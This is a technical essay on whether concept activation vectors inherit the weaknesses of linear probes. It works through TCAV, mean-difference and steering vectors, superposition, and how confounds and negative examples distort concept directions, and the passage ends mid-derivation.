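# Do concept vectors inherit the limitations of linear probes?

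## What a concept vector is and how a probe produces one

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network that researchers take to stand for a human concept, such as "striped" or "truthful". They use these vectors to find out what a trained network relies on, such as whether stripes matter when an image classifier labels a photo "zebra", and, more recently, to steer a network's behaviour. The best-known way to obtain one is to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the network's internal numbers. Linear probes have known weaknesses. For instance, a probe can pick up the wrong feature and still score well. Many newer concept vectors are made without a probe, but it is not obvious that they avoid these weaknesses.

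### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The numbers a layer computes for one input are that layer's activations. Two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper, and three mark a point in a room. A longer list marks a point in a space with more dimensions, where lengths, angles and flat surfaces work as usual. The last block of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, outputs 2,048 numbers at each position in a 7 by 7 grid, so each photo becomes a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions.

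Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a way to measure what such points contain. They took the activations of one layer at a time and trained a linear classifier to predict the photo's label from them, while the network itself stayed fixed. They likened these probes to thermometers placed at many spots in the network. For a yes-or-no label, a linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset:

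score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the offset, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add the products". A positive score counts as yes. The points where the score is zero form a flat boundary, a line when there are two activations and a hyperplane when there are more. Two sets of points are linearly separable if some hyperplane divides them without error.

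In ResNet-50, the probe's error on held-out photos fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. Later layers can't add information about a photo beyond what they receive from earlier ones, so the error fell because they rearrange the photos' representations in a way that lets a flat boundary separate them.

### The recipe for "striped"

Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the network's own output classes, though they noted that any other label would work. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used labels for human concepts instead and focused on the probe's weights. Their running example is a classifier that recognises zebras but was trained without the label "striped". An analyst wants to know whether stripes affect its predictions.

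The analyst gathers photos of striped things (the concept examples) and a set of random photos (the negative examples). The concept set can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine, and "arms" still came out as more important than the other concepts they tried. The analyst then runs every photo through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the analyst keeps only the direction of its weights, scaled to length 1. Kim and colleagues call this a concept activation vector, or CAV.

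The weight vector w is a natural choice because it is perpendicular to the boundary. Moving along the boundary keeps the score at zero, so that movement has no component along w. Moving along w raises the classifier's score for "striped" fastest. This assumes that a single direction can represent a concept (the single-direction assumption). Kim and colleagues relied on earlier findings about linear structure in networks to support this assumption.

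Suppose a layer had only two activations, a₁ and a₂. Two striped photos give activations of (3, 6) and (8, 4), and two random photos give (0, 2) and (2, 0). A support vector machine, a linear classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side, gives the line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 20.5. Its weights point along (3, 4), and dividing that vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV v = (0.6, 0.8).

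On real layers, these classifiers are usually 80–95% accurate, according to *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024). In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke trained probes on ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, each with 50 photos that showed the concept and 50 that did not. Every probe separated its training photos perfectly, because 100 points are easy to separate in a space with far more than 100 dimensions. On held-out photos, the average accuracy was 81%. Perfect separation also means that plain logistic regression, another common choice of classifier, has no best length for its weight vector, because its training loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore use only the direction of the weight vector.

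### From the vector to a score

A direction by itself does not tell the analyst whether "striped" matters for "zebra". For that, Kim and colleagues ask how the zebra output changes when the activations move slightly along v. Write h(a) for the network's raw output for "zebra" as a function of the activations a. Its gradient, ∇h(a), lists how fast the output changes as each activation grows. The conceptual sensitivity for a photo x with activations a is

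S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

A positive value means that a small step in the "striped" direction raises the zebra output for this photo. To get from single photos to the whole class, Kim and colleagues count:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photos)

TCAV stands for "testing with concept activation vectors". With v = (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra photos, the sums could look like this:

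| Zebra photo | Gradient of the zebra output | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| B | (1, 2) | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| C | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4 |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of each value, so photo B counts the same as photo D, even though photo B's sensitivity is eleven times as large. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the sizes.

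A score of 0.5 is neutral. Any two sets of photos produce a vector, even sets drawn at random, and the score can change between training runs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random negatives, and accept a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one network, this test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras at one layer.

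They also tried the TCAV score on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see how far it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores tracked this accuracy. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the score of the image concept rose as captions became less reliable. This is decent evidence that the method can work, but it is a fairly easy test, since a caption and a photographed cucumber are much easier to tell apart than, say, stripes and zigzags.

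### What others have built on the recipe

The smallest change is to drop the classifier. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) instead subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the concept examples, and calls the resulting mean-difference vector a pattern-CAV. In the toy example, the average is (5.5, 5) for the concept examples and (1, 1) for the negative examples. The difference, (4.5, 4), points along roughly (0.75, 0.66), about 12 degrees away from the CAV's direction of (0.6, 0.8). With the same photos and the same network, this change in direction makes photo D's sensitivity slightly negative and lowers the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5.

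Other work leaves the vectors as they are and uses them to make predictions. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) collect many CAVs, describe each input only by how far it points along each one, and train a small linear predictor on those descriptions. On one set of skin-lesion images, a predictor using eight medical concepts scored 0.947 and the original network scored 0.963, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

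A steering vector is a concept vector added to a model's activations while it runs to change its output. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) compute steering vectors by averaging the difference in activations between paired prompts that contain the same question but end in opposite answers. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) builds some steering vectors from averages and others from a probe's weights, using 50 positive and 50 negative text samples for each.

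Two proposals replace the single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) represents a concept as a region of activation space, which may consist of several separate clusters, and uses a classifier whose boundary can be curved to find that region. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) trains a nonlinear function to predict the concept and uses the function's gradient, which can point in a different direction for every input. If the function is linear instead, the resulting measure has the same sign as conceptual sensitivity.

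Sparse autoencoders find directions first, and people work out afterwards what each one stands for. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions out of a large stock. Its training needs no labels, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses. One way to interpret a direction, described in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), is to look at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

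### What it means to inherit a limitation

A method inherits a limitation of linear probes if the same failure remains when the method is applied to the same model, concept and examples. One can test this by finding a failure in a probe's vector, switching to the other method while keeping those three fixed, and measuring the failure again.

Suppose most of the striped photos show animals standing on grass and few of the random ones do. Grass is then a confound, a feature that occurs with the concept in the examples but is not the concept itself, and the probe's vector may respond to grass as well as to stripes. The average of the striped photos also includes the grass, so the mean-difference vector may respond to it too. If it does, it has inherited the limitation, even though it was computed without a probe.

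Researchers also use "inherit" more loosely. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) states that its method for tracing computations inside a network inherits the quality of a component it relies on, so the method cannot detect anything that component misses. The operational definition is broader in one respect, because it also covers methods that share no component with a probe but fail in the same way. Sparse autoencoders fit it a little awkwardly because they learn directions without concept examples. Someone then uses examples to decide which direction means "striped", and a fair comparison has to use the same photos as the probe for that step.

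The test must also measure the failure directly, because good performance on a later task doesn't rule it out. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) shows that a bottleneck built from random, meaningless directions can still reach competitive accuracy. With enough random directions, the final classifier can in effect reconstruct the original activations and use those instead of the supposed concepts.

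Whether concept vectors inherit the limitations of linear probes depends on the method, because producing a vector involves a series of separate choices and each newer method changes different ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) makes a similar point about probing in general, which it breaks down into the network, its training data, the classifier, the classifier's training data and the measure of performance.

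| Method | Labelled concept examples | What produces the representation | One fixed direction per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAV | yes | weights of a linear classifier | yes |
| Mean-difference vector | yes | difference of averages | yes |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | yes, in the standard version | usually weights of a linear classifier | yes |
| Steering vector | yes | usually difference of averages | yes |
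| Concept region | yes | classifier with a curved boundary | no |
| Nonlinear concept function | yes | trained nonlinear function | no |
| Sparse autoencoder | not for training | reconstruction of activations | yes |

Replacing the classifier with averages might fix a fault caused by how classifiers set their weights, but the resulting vector can still reflect the grass in the photos. A curved boundary can fit a concept whose examples form several clusters, but it can also separate the photos by their grass. Even changing the step that causes a fault may not fix it. A concept region still comes from a classifier trained to separate two sets of examples, so problems caused by optimizing for separation may remain.

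Belinkov points out that a probe can detect a property in a network's activations even if the network does not use that property. A more accurate vector would not prevent an analyst from wrongly concluding that the network uses it.

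## Where the single-direction assumption comes from

Kim and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a concept such as "striped" corresponds to a single direction. They cited earlier work in which directions inside a network seemed to carry meaning, chiefly word-vector arithmetic, an experiment with random directions, Alain and Bengio's probes, and a method for labelling single neurons. All of this work supports a weaker claim than a CAV requires, and two of the papers contradict each other.

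### Arithmetic with words

In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained a simple network to predict which words occur near a given word. Training produced a vector for each word, a list of 300 numbers in their main tests. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gave a point closer to "Paris" than to any other word. The difference between a capital's vector and its country's vector was roughly the same for different countries, although the network was trained without labels for which cities were capitals.

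Adding word vectors works partly because the network scores each nearby word with a dot product and turns the score into a probability with an exponential. Adding two vectors therefore roughly multiplies the two words' predictions, so only words that fit both contexts score high. This is why "Russia" plus "river" is close to "Volga River". Mikolov and colleagues thought the pattern extended beyond this kind of network, because highly nonlinear recurrent networks also got better at analogies with more training data.

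Their best version solved 61% of the main set of analogies, after they had excluded the question's own words from the possible answers. The result also depends on the choice of analogies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. So some relations seem to have a consistent direction, but one can't assume that a new relation does.

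These vectors also differ from a CAV. The step from "Spain" to "Madrid" is a difference between examples, so it resembles a mean-difference vector more than a classifier's weights. Later work on language made a weaker claim than one direction per concept. Under the linear subspace hypothesis, which *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) credits to Bolukbasi and colleagues, all information about a concept lies in a linear subspace, which can have several dimensions.

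### Neurons and random directions

Researchers often interpreted a neuron in an image network by looking at the images that activated it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same for random directions, which are random weighted sums of neurons, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, an early image classifier, the top images for a random direction seemed to share a theme as often as those for a single neuron.

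This made it natural to look for concepts in any direction, but it also weakens some of the evidence for CAVs. If almost every direction has a coherent set of top images, coherent images don't show that a direction is special. Kim and colleagues relied partly on this kind of check when they sorted photos of stripes by how closely their activations pointed along a CAV for "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes. A match with the intended concept is better evidence than coherence alone, but it's still a judgement by eye.

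In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well individual neurons matched human concepts, instead of judging the match by eye. They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these areas with the outlines of each concept. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap, divided by the total area that either one covered, was above 0.04. They then randomly rotated the axes of a 256-neuron layer of AlexNet, so that each new axis was a mixture of the original neurons. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If random directions were as meaningful as neurons, it should have stayed about the same.

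A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), suggests how visual inspection could have misled people. In its top images, one mixture of neurons looked like a consistent "head" detector, but its overlap with the outlined heads was lower across the whole dataset.

This doesn't count against concept directions themselves. Rotation keeps all the information in the layer, and a linear probe would do equally well afterwards because its weights can rotate too. The experiment does show that directions matching a concept are unusual, so an analyst has to find the right one. Kim and colleagues cite Bau and colleagues for the claim that a linear classifier will find it, but the experiment doesn't show this, because Bau and colleagues scored existing neurons and trained no classifier.

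### From output classes to chosen concepts

Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers to predict the network's own output classes, which are the easiest case for a linear classifier. The last step of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so training pushes the final layer to make those classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio describe any separability in earlier layers as a by-product. Training puts no comparable pressure on the network to make a concept like "striped" linearly separable.

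They also found that a probe can benefit from layers that have learned nothing. In an untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% because the random layers transformed the images in a useful way. An accurate probe therefore doesn't imply that the network has learned the concept.

Kim and colleagues moved from output classes to user-chosen concepts. They describe the network's state as a point in one vector space, whose axes are things like activations, and human concepts as the axes of a second space. An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second, and they call it "linear interpretability" when that function is linear. The term describes the function the analyst chose. An analyst can fit a linear function to any network, whether or not the network stores the concept linearly.

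Whether a linear probe works can depend on which concept it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99% at one layer. Someone who tried only "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network doesn't represent the board linearly.

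### Three claims in one assumption

An analyst who treats a CAV as the direction of "striped" is making three claims:

1. **Separability:** a hyperplane divides the activations of striped photos from those of other photos.
2. **Direction:** the normal to that hyperplane is the direction in which the activations move if someone adds stripes to a photo and changes nothing else.
3. **Use:** the network relies on that direction to compute its output.

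Kim and colleagues move from separability to direction without justifying the step. They introduce a CAV as a vector pointing towards the concept's examples, then compute it as the normal to a boundary.

The toy layer from the previous section shows why this is a problem. The support vector machine's line separates the striped photos, at (3, 6) and (8, 4), from the random ones, at (0, 2) and (2, 0), but so do the vertical line a₁ = 2.5 and the horizontal line a₂ = 3. The normals of these last two lines, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, so at most one of them can be the direction of "striped". With the four zebra photos from before, (1, 0) gives a neutral TCAV score of 0.5 and (0, 1) gives 0.75.

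Now suppose we know the right direction for "striped". Stripes change only a₁, so the direction is (1, 0), even though the striped photos also have a higher a₂ because they contain more grass. Suppose also that the zebra output is 2a₂. The output then depends on grass and not on stripes, although the activations represent stripes perfectly.

TCAV gives the correct result if it uses the right vector. The gradient of the output is (0, 2) for every photo, so the conceptual sensitivity along (1, 0) is zero. Along the support vector machine's CAV, (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.6 for every photo, which gives the highest possible TCAV score, 1. The analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes matter for every zebra. Repeating the procedure with new random photos wouldn't help if those photos also contained less grass, because the score would be 1 each time.

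A concept can also have a clear direction without being separable. If stripes add 1 to a₁ in every photo, but a₁ varies between 0 and 10 for unrelated reasons, a probe will do little better than chance.

A mean-difference vector is computed without a classifier, so it doesn't need the separability claim. An analyst who interprets the vector as the direction of "striped" still needs the direction claim, and one who uses it to draw conclusions about the network's behaviour also needs the use claim.

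### Why separating the examples is so easy

Of the three claims, separability is the easiest to check, and a CAV's training examples usually pass. This is weak evidence. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a hyperplane can separate. Take N points in d dimensions, placed so that they don't line up in some special way (in two dimensions, no three may lie on a line). There are 2^N ways to label each point "yes" or "no", and the number that a hyperplane can separate is

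2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the four photos and two activations of the toy example, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16 labellings. If someone had labelled those photos by tossing coins, a line would still have separated them seven times out of eight.

When there are at most d + 1 points, the formula gives 2^N, so a hyperplane can separate any labelling. For 100 photos, 99 activations are enough. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues would have found the same perfect separation with coin-toss labels as they did with their 148 concepts.

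The share of separable labellings falls to one half only when the number of photos reaches 2(d + 1), where d is the number of activations. The last block of ResNet-50 has 100,352 activations, so this would take about 200,000 photos, while Kim and colleagues sometimes used 30 per concept. Alain and Bengio recognized this problem and suggested reducing the number of activations, for instance by pooling them over the positions in an image. In ResNet-50, pooling would still leave 2,048 activations, so reaching one half would take 4,098 photos.

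With so many dimensions, infinitely many hyperplanes can separate the classes, and the training procedure determines which one the analyst gets. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that ordinary stochastic gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, while Adam, another common algorithm, reaches clearly different weights on the same data.

Accuracy on held-out photos is better evidence. Coin-toss labels would give about 50% on a balanced test set, and the 148 probes averaged 81%, so they had found a pattern that carries over to new photos. That pattern might still be a confound that is also present in the new photos.

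A high score on held-out data from one dataset doesn't guarantee that a CAV represents a concept in general. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer trained gender CAVs on language models' representations of short biographies. These CAVs reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, on other biographies from the same dataset. CAVs trained on other datasets scored only 0.45 on the biographies. Some of the drop may come from the classifier's offset, which can be wrong for a new dataset even if the direction is right.

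### Superposition

Separability is weak evidence that concepts have directions. Another reason to expect directions is that single neurons are a poor alternative. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), researchers turned to directions largely because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a more theoretical argument. They use "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, and they call a representation linear if the activations are a weighted sum of feature directions:

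a = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Here W₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is how strongly it is present. Networks mostly compute weighted sums, so a neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces features of this kind. The next layer can pick out such a feature in one step, whereas decoding a nonlinear format would generally take more layers. Separate directions may also help a network generalise to new combinations of features.

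A network probably needs many more features than it has dimensions, but a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks fit the extra features in through superposition, which uses directions that are almost perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Because they overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other, but this does little harm if only a few are present at a time.

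"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated this with tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

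In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, its dot product with either neighbour's direction is 0.31, and with each of the other two it is −0.81. The network removes the larger errors by setting negative values to zero, and an offset can remove the rest. A concept vector includes neither step, so an analyst who uses the dot product alone will also pick up the neighbouring features. Superposition therefore causes some entanglement even if the vector is exactly right.

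Elhage and colleagues also help explain why rotating AlexNet's activations destroyed so many detectors. Word vectors have no special axes, but when a layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, the neurons' axes differ from other directions, and features are more likely to line up with them.

This is a good reason to expect some directions to be meaningful, but a weaker reason to expect one for every concept a user might think of. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. They also distinguish features such as "cat" and "car" from mixtures of the two, and a user's concept could easily be a mixture of this kind. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* adds that scaling up a layer's activations can switch later neurons on or off, so a direction may not have the same effect at every strength.

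Much of the later literature takes the idea for granted. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed use the hypothesis mainly to justify probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. An analyst can't tell from the weak version whether "striped" is a direction.

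### Measuring a concept and changing it

Even if a concept has a direction, the best vector for detecting it may not be the best one for adding it. For example, two neighbouring features in the pentagon have directions (1, 0) and (0.31, 0.95). To add the first feature, one moves along (1, 0). To measure it without picking up the second, one needs a vector perpendicular to (0.31, 0.95), such as (0.95, −0.31), which is 18 degrees from (1, 0).

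*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) made this distinction precise. It defines a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues summarise three senses in which a concept can then be linear: the differences between the words in each pair may share a subspace, a linear probe may be able to measure the concept, or adding a steering vector may be able to change it.

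To connect these, Park and colleagues look at the last step of a language model. The model represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next word as another, and it computes the word's probability from their dot product. Different sets of vectors can give the same dot products. Suppose the text vector is (1, 1) and a word vector is (2, 1), so their dot product is 3. If we double the first number in every text vector and halve it in every word vector, these two become (2, 1) and (1, 1), and their dot product is still 3. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix A and the text vectors by its inverse transpose doesn't change the model's predictions.

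However, doubling the first coordinate does change the angles. The text directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but they become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. This is a problem for any method that relies on the perpendicular to a boundary, because what counts as perpendicular depends on an arbitrary choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related point by describing the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

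Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Gender and language can, for example, because a word can change from masculine to feminine without changing from English to French. Under this "causal inner product", the vector for measuring a concept and the vector for changing it coincide, whereas they can differ under the ordinary dot product, which standard CAVs use. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another survey, credits the causal inner product with bringing probing and steering into one geometric framework.

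The evidence for this account is mixed. In one version of the language model Llama 2, Park and colleagues found linear representations for gender, plurals, translation and capitals, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. The vectors for independent concepts were also perpendicular, but Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The definition also depends on having suitable word pairs, and some concepts, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", have no obvious counterpart to pair with.

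The proofs cover only a language model's final layer, which is their main limitation for CAVs. Analysts often compute CAVs at intermediate layers, where the proofs don't guarantee that the vector that detects "striped" is also the one that adds it.

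## How the choice of examples shapes the vector

Even if "striped" has a direction at some layer, an analyst still has to find it from photos, and striped photos differ from other photos in more than stripes. The probe's labels separate the two groups of photos but don't specify which difference the analyst had in mind.

### Why accuracy rewards confounds

If 45 of the 50 striped photos show grass but only 5 of the 50 random ones do, a probe that detects only grass classifies 90 of the 100 photos correctly. If the layer's signal for stripes is noisy and would give only 85% accuracy alone, grass is the better clue, and combining the two will usually beat using either one. Training favors any feature that separates the two sets, so the probe ends up using both. Only ten photos break the grass pattern, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit those ten while still relying on grass. Held-out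 photos from the same source won't reveal this reliance, because grass and stripes tend to appear together in them too.

For a mean-difference vector, the amount of grass is easy to work out. Suppose stripes add a vector s to a photo's activations, grass adds a vector g, and everything else averages out. Then

mean-difference vector = s + (p₊ − p₋) g

where p₊ is the share of concept examples that show grass and p₋ is the share of negative examples that do. With 90% and 10%, the vector is s + 0.8g. Real layers are not this neatly additive, but the formula shows what the damage depends on: how strongly the network responds to the confound, and how unevenly the two sets contain it. Collecting more photos of the same kind changes neither.

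### Probes trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how far confounds alone can carry a probe. They used ResNet-50 and the 148 concepts mentioned earlier, all of them objects such as "car", "dog" and "building". For each concept, they went through four steps:

1. Train a standard probe on 50 photos with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on further photos without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing it.
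3. Train a new probe that treats these false positives as its concept examples and uses the original 50 negatives.
4. Test both probes on 100 other photos with the object and 100 without it.

The false-positive probe's training data contained no example of the concept, yet the probe reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe. The false positives suggested that much of the accuracy for "car" came from detecting roads and buildings, and much of the accuracy for "building" came from detecting the sky.

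The two probes' vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) For comparison, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report a similarity of 0.44 between the standard vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often share a room. The vectors for "countertop" and "toilet" were closer, at 0.54, but still below the 0.62 average.

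These numbers probably overstate the role of confounds. The false-positive probe is trained on photos that the standard probe scored highly, and both probes use the same negatives, so some of their similarity comes from how they were trained. False positives can also share real features with the concept. Those for "dog" seemed to involve features of other living animals, and fur is arguably part of what a dog looks like. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, a definition broad enough to include fur.

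Other evidence suggests that the standard vectors do contain their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 of ResNet-50's output classes. A small step along the "dog" vector raised the outputs for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed near the neutral 50%. So the vector seems to be a mixture of dogs and their usual surroundings. A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much of each the vector contains, because a probe can reach 74% without any dogs.

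### Measuring whether a vector matches its concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore propose three other kinds of measurement.

Hard accuracy is a probe's accuracy on test photos whose backgrounds have been replaced with random images that don't contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by their pasture should fail on these photos. In this experiment, the standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, and guessing would give 50%. Some of the drop may be because photos with pasted backgrounds look unnatural.

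A linear probe's score is the sum of contributions from each position in the image. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside outlines people drew around the objects. For the standard probes, it was 16%. The other 84% may not all be background, because an activation near an object can still respond to it.

Augmentation robustness measures how little a vector responds to changes that leave the concept intact, such as mirroring the photo or replacing its background. If the change moves the activations by Δ, the robustness for that photo is

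1 − |v · Δ| / ‖Δ‖

where v is the vector, scaled to length 1, and ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. The result is 1 if the activations move at right angles to v, and 0 if they move exactly along it. The standard vectors scored 0.94 for replaced backgrounds, which sounds excellent. But in a space with this many dimensions, a random direction would score above 0.99, because it is nearly perpendicular to almost everything. The standard vectors respond to the background much more than chance would predict.

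### Red triangles

A confound is especially awkward if it is another concept that the analyst wants to test. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector entangled with a second concept if its dot product is higher for images with that concept than for images without it. To study the effect, they created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated pictures that each contain four coloured and textured shapes. They trained a small network on each of three versions:

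- In the independent version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely.
- In the partly linked version, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also have other colours.
- In the fully linked version, every triangle is red and every red shape is a triangle.

The "red" and "triangle" vectors had no positive similarity in the independent version and a small positive similarity in the partly linked version. In the fully linked version, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

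Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on texture and shape. In the independent version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. In the partly linked version, "red" scored high too. Yet 2,374 of the 5,000 test pictures contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of them correctly. A network that relied on red would have missed the blue and green ones. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the high score for "red" was misleading and arose because its vector partly pointed towards "triangle".

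The network's perfect record shows that it didn't require red to identify a triangle. In principle, it could still have used red as extra evidence, since this would never have caused a mistake in the partly linked version.

It is also unclear whether the entanglement came from the examples or from the network. In the partly linked version, the concept examples for "red" all showed red triangles, because that version allowed no other red shapes. A vector for "red" and a vector for "red" with some "triangle" mixed in can separate such examples from the negatives equally well. But the network had learned from the same kind of pictures, so it may have represented the two concepts along overlapping directions, in which case better examples would not help.

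Entanglement can also be negative. The vectors for different colours pointed away from each other, so the "red" vector partly represented "not blue" and "not green". The links between concepts are less clear-cut in photos. In an ImageNet network, the "sidewalk" vector resembled the "hedge" vector, and many of the hedge photos showed a path or a road.

### What the negative examples contribute

Analysts usually choose the concept examples more carefully than the negatives, although both determine the vector. Nicolson and colleagues show the consequences in a ResNet-50 they trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks or visible blood vessels. Experts had labelled each feature as absent, or as either regular or irregular (for some features, typical or atypical).

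With random images as negatives, the CAVs' accuracy was only 50–65%. When Nicolson and colleagues used images without the concept instead, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vectors' meaning seems to have changed too. Concepts with opposite meanings now often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity with only one other, the vector for "irregular vascular structures" (0.11). This pattern did not appear with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that it arose because the opposites had the same negatives.

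Suppose, for example, that visible blood vessels raise a₁ by 3, while a₂ goes up by 1 if the vessels are regular and down by 1 if they are irregular. Images without vessels lie at (0, 0), so the mean-difference vectors are (3, 1) for "regular" and (3, −1) for "irregular". Their cosine similarity is 0.8, and both mainly detect whether an image contains vessels.

The TCAV scores did not reveal any problem with the vectors. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and the scores were similar with either set of negatives. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless reject both sets of vectors, because one barely detects the concepts and the other probably represents something else.

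Comparing the opposites directly would avoid the problem in the small example. Subtracting the average for "irregular" from the average for "regular" gives (0, 2), which no longer depends on whether there are vessels. Kim and colleagues proposed this kind of comparison in their original paper and called the result a relative CAV. They noticed that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have vectors far from perpendicular. A relative CAV uses examples of related concepts as negatives, for example dotted and meshed textures for "striped".

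A CAV trained to separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones has a narrower meaning than a standard CAV, because it indicates only whether an image is more striped than dotted or meshed. A high TCAV score then means that stripes favour the zebra output more than the other two textures do, which could be true even if adding stripes to a plain surface had no effect.

There is a theoretical reason why the negatives matter so much. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the examples as random draws from two distributions, so the resulting vector is random too. For the mean-difference vector, they derive

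expected vector = μ₊ − μ₋

covariance = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

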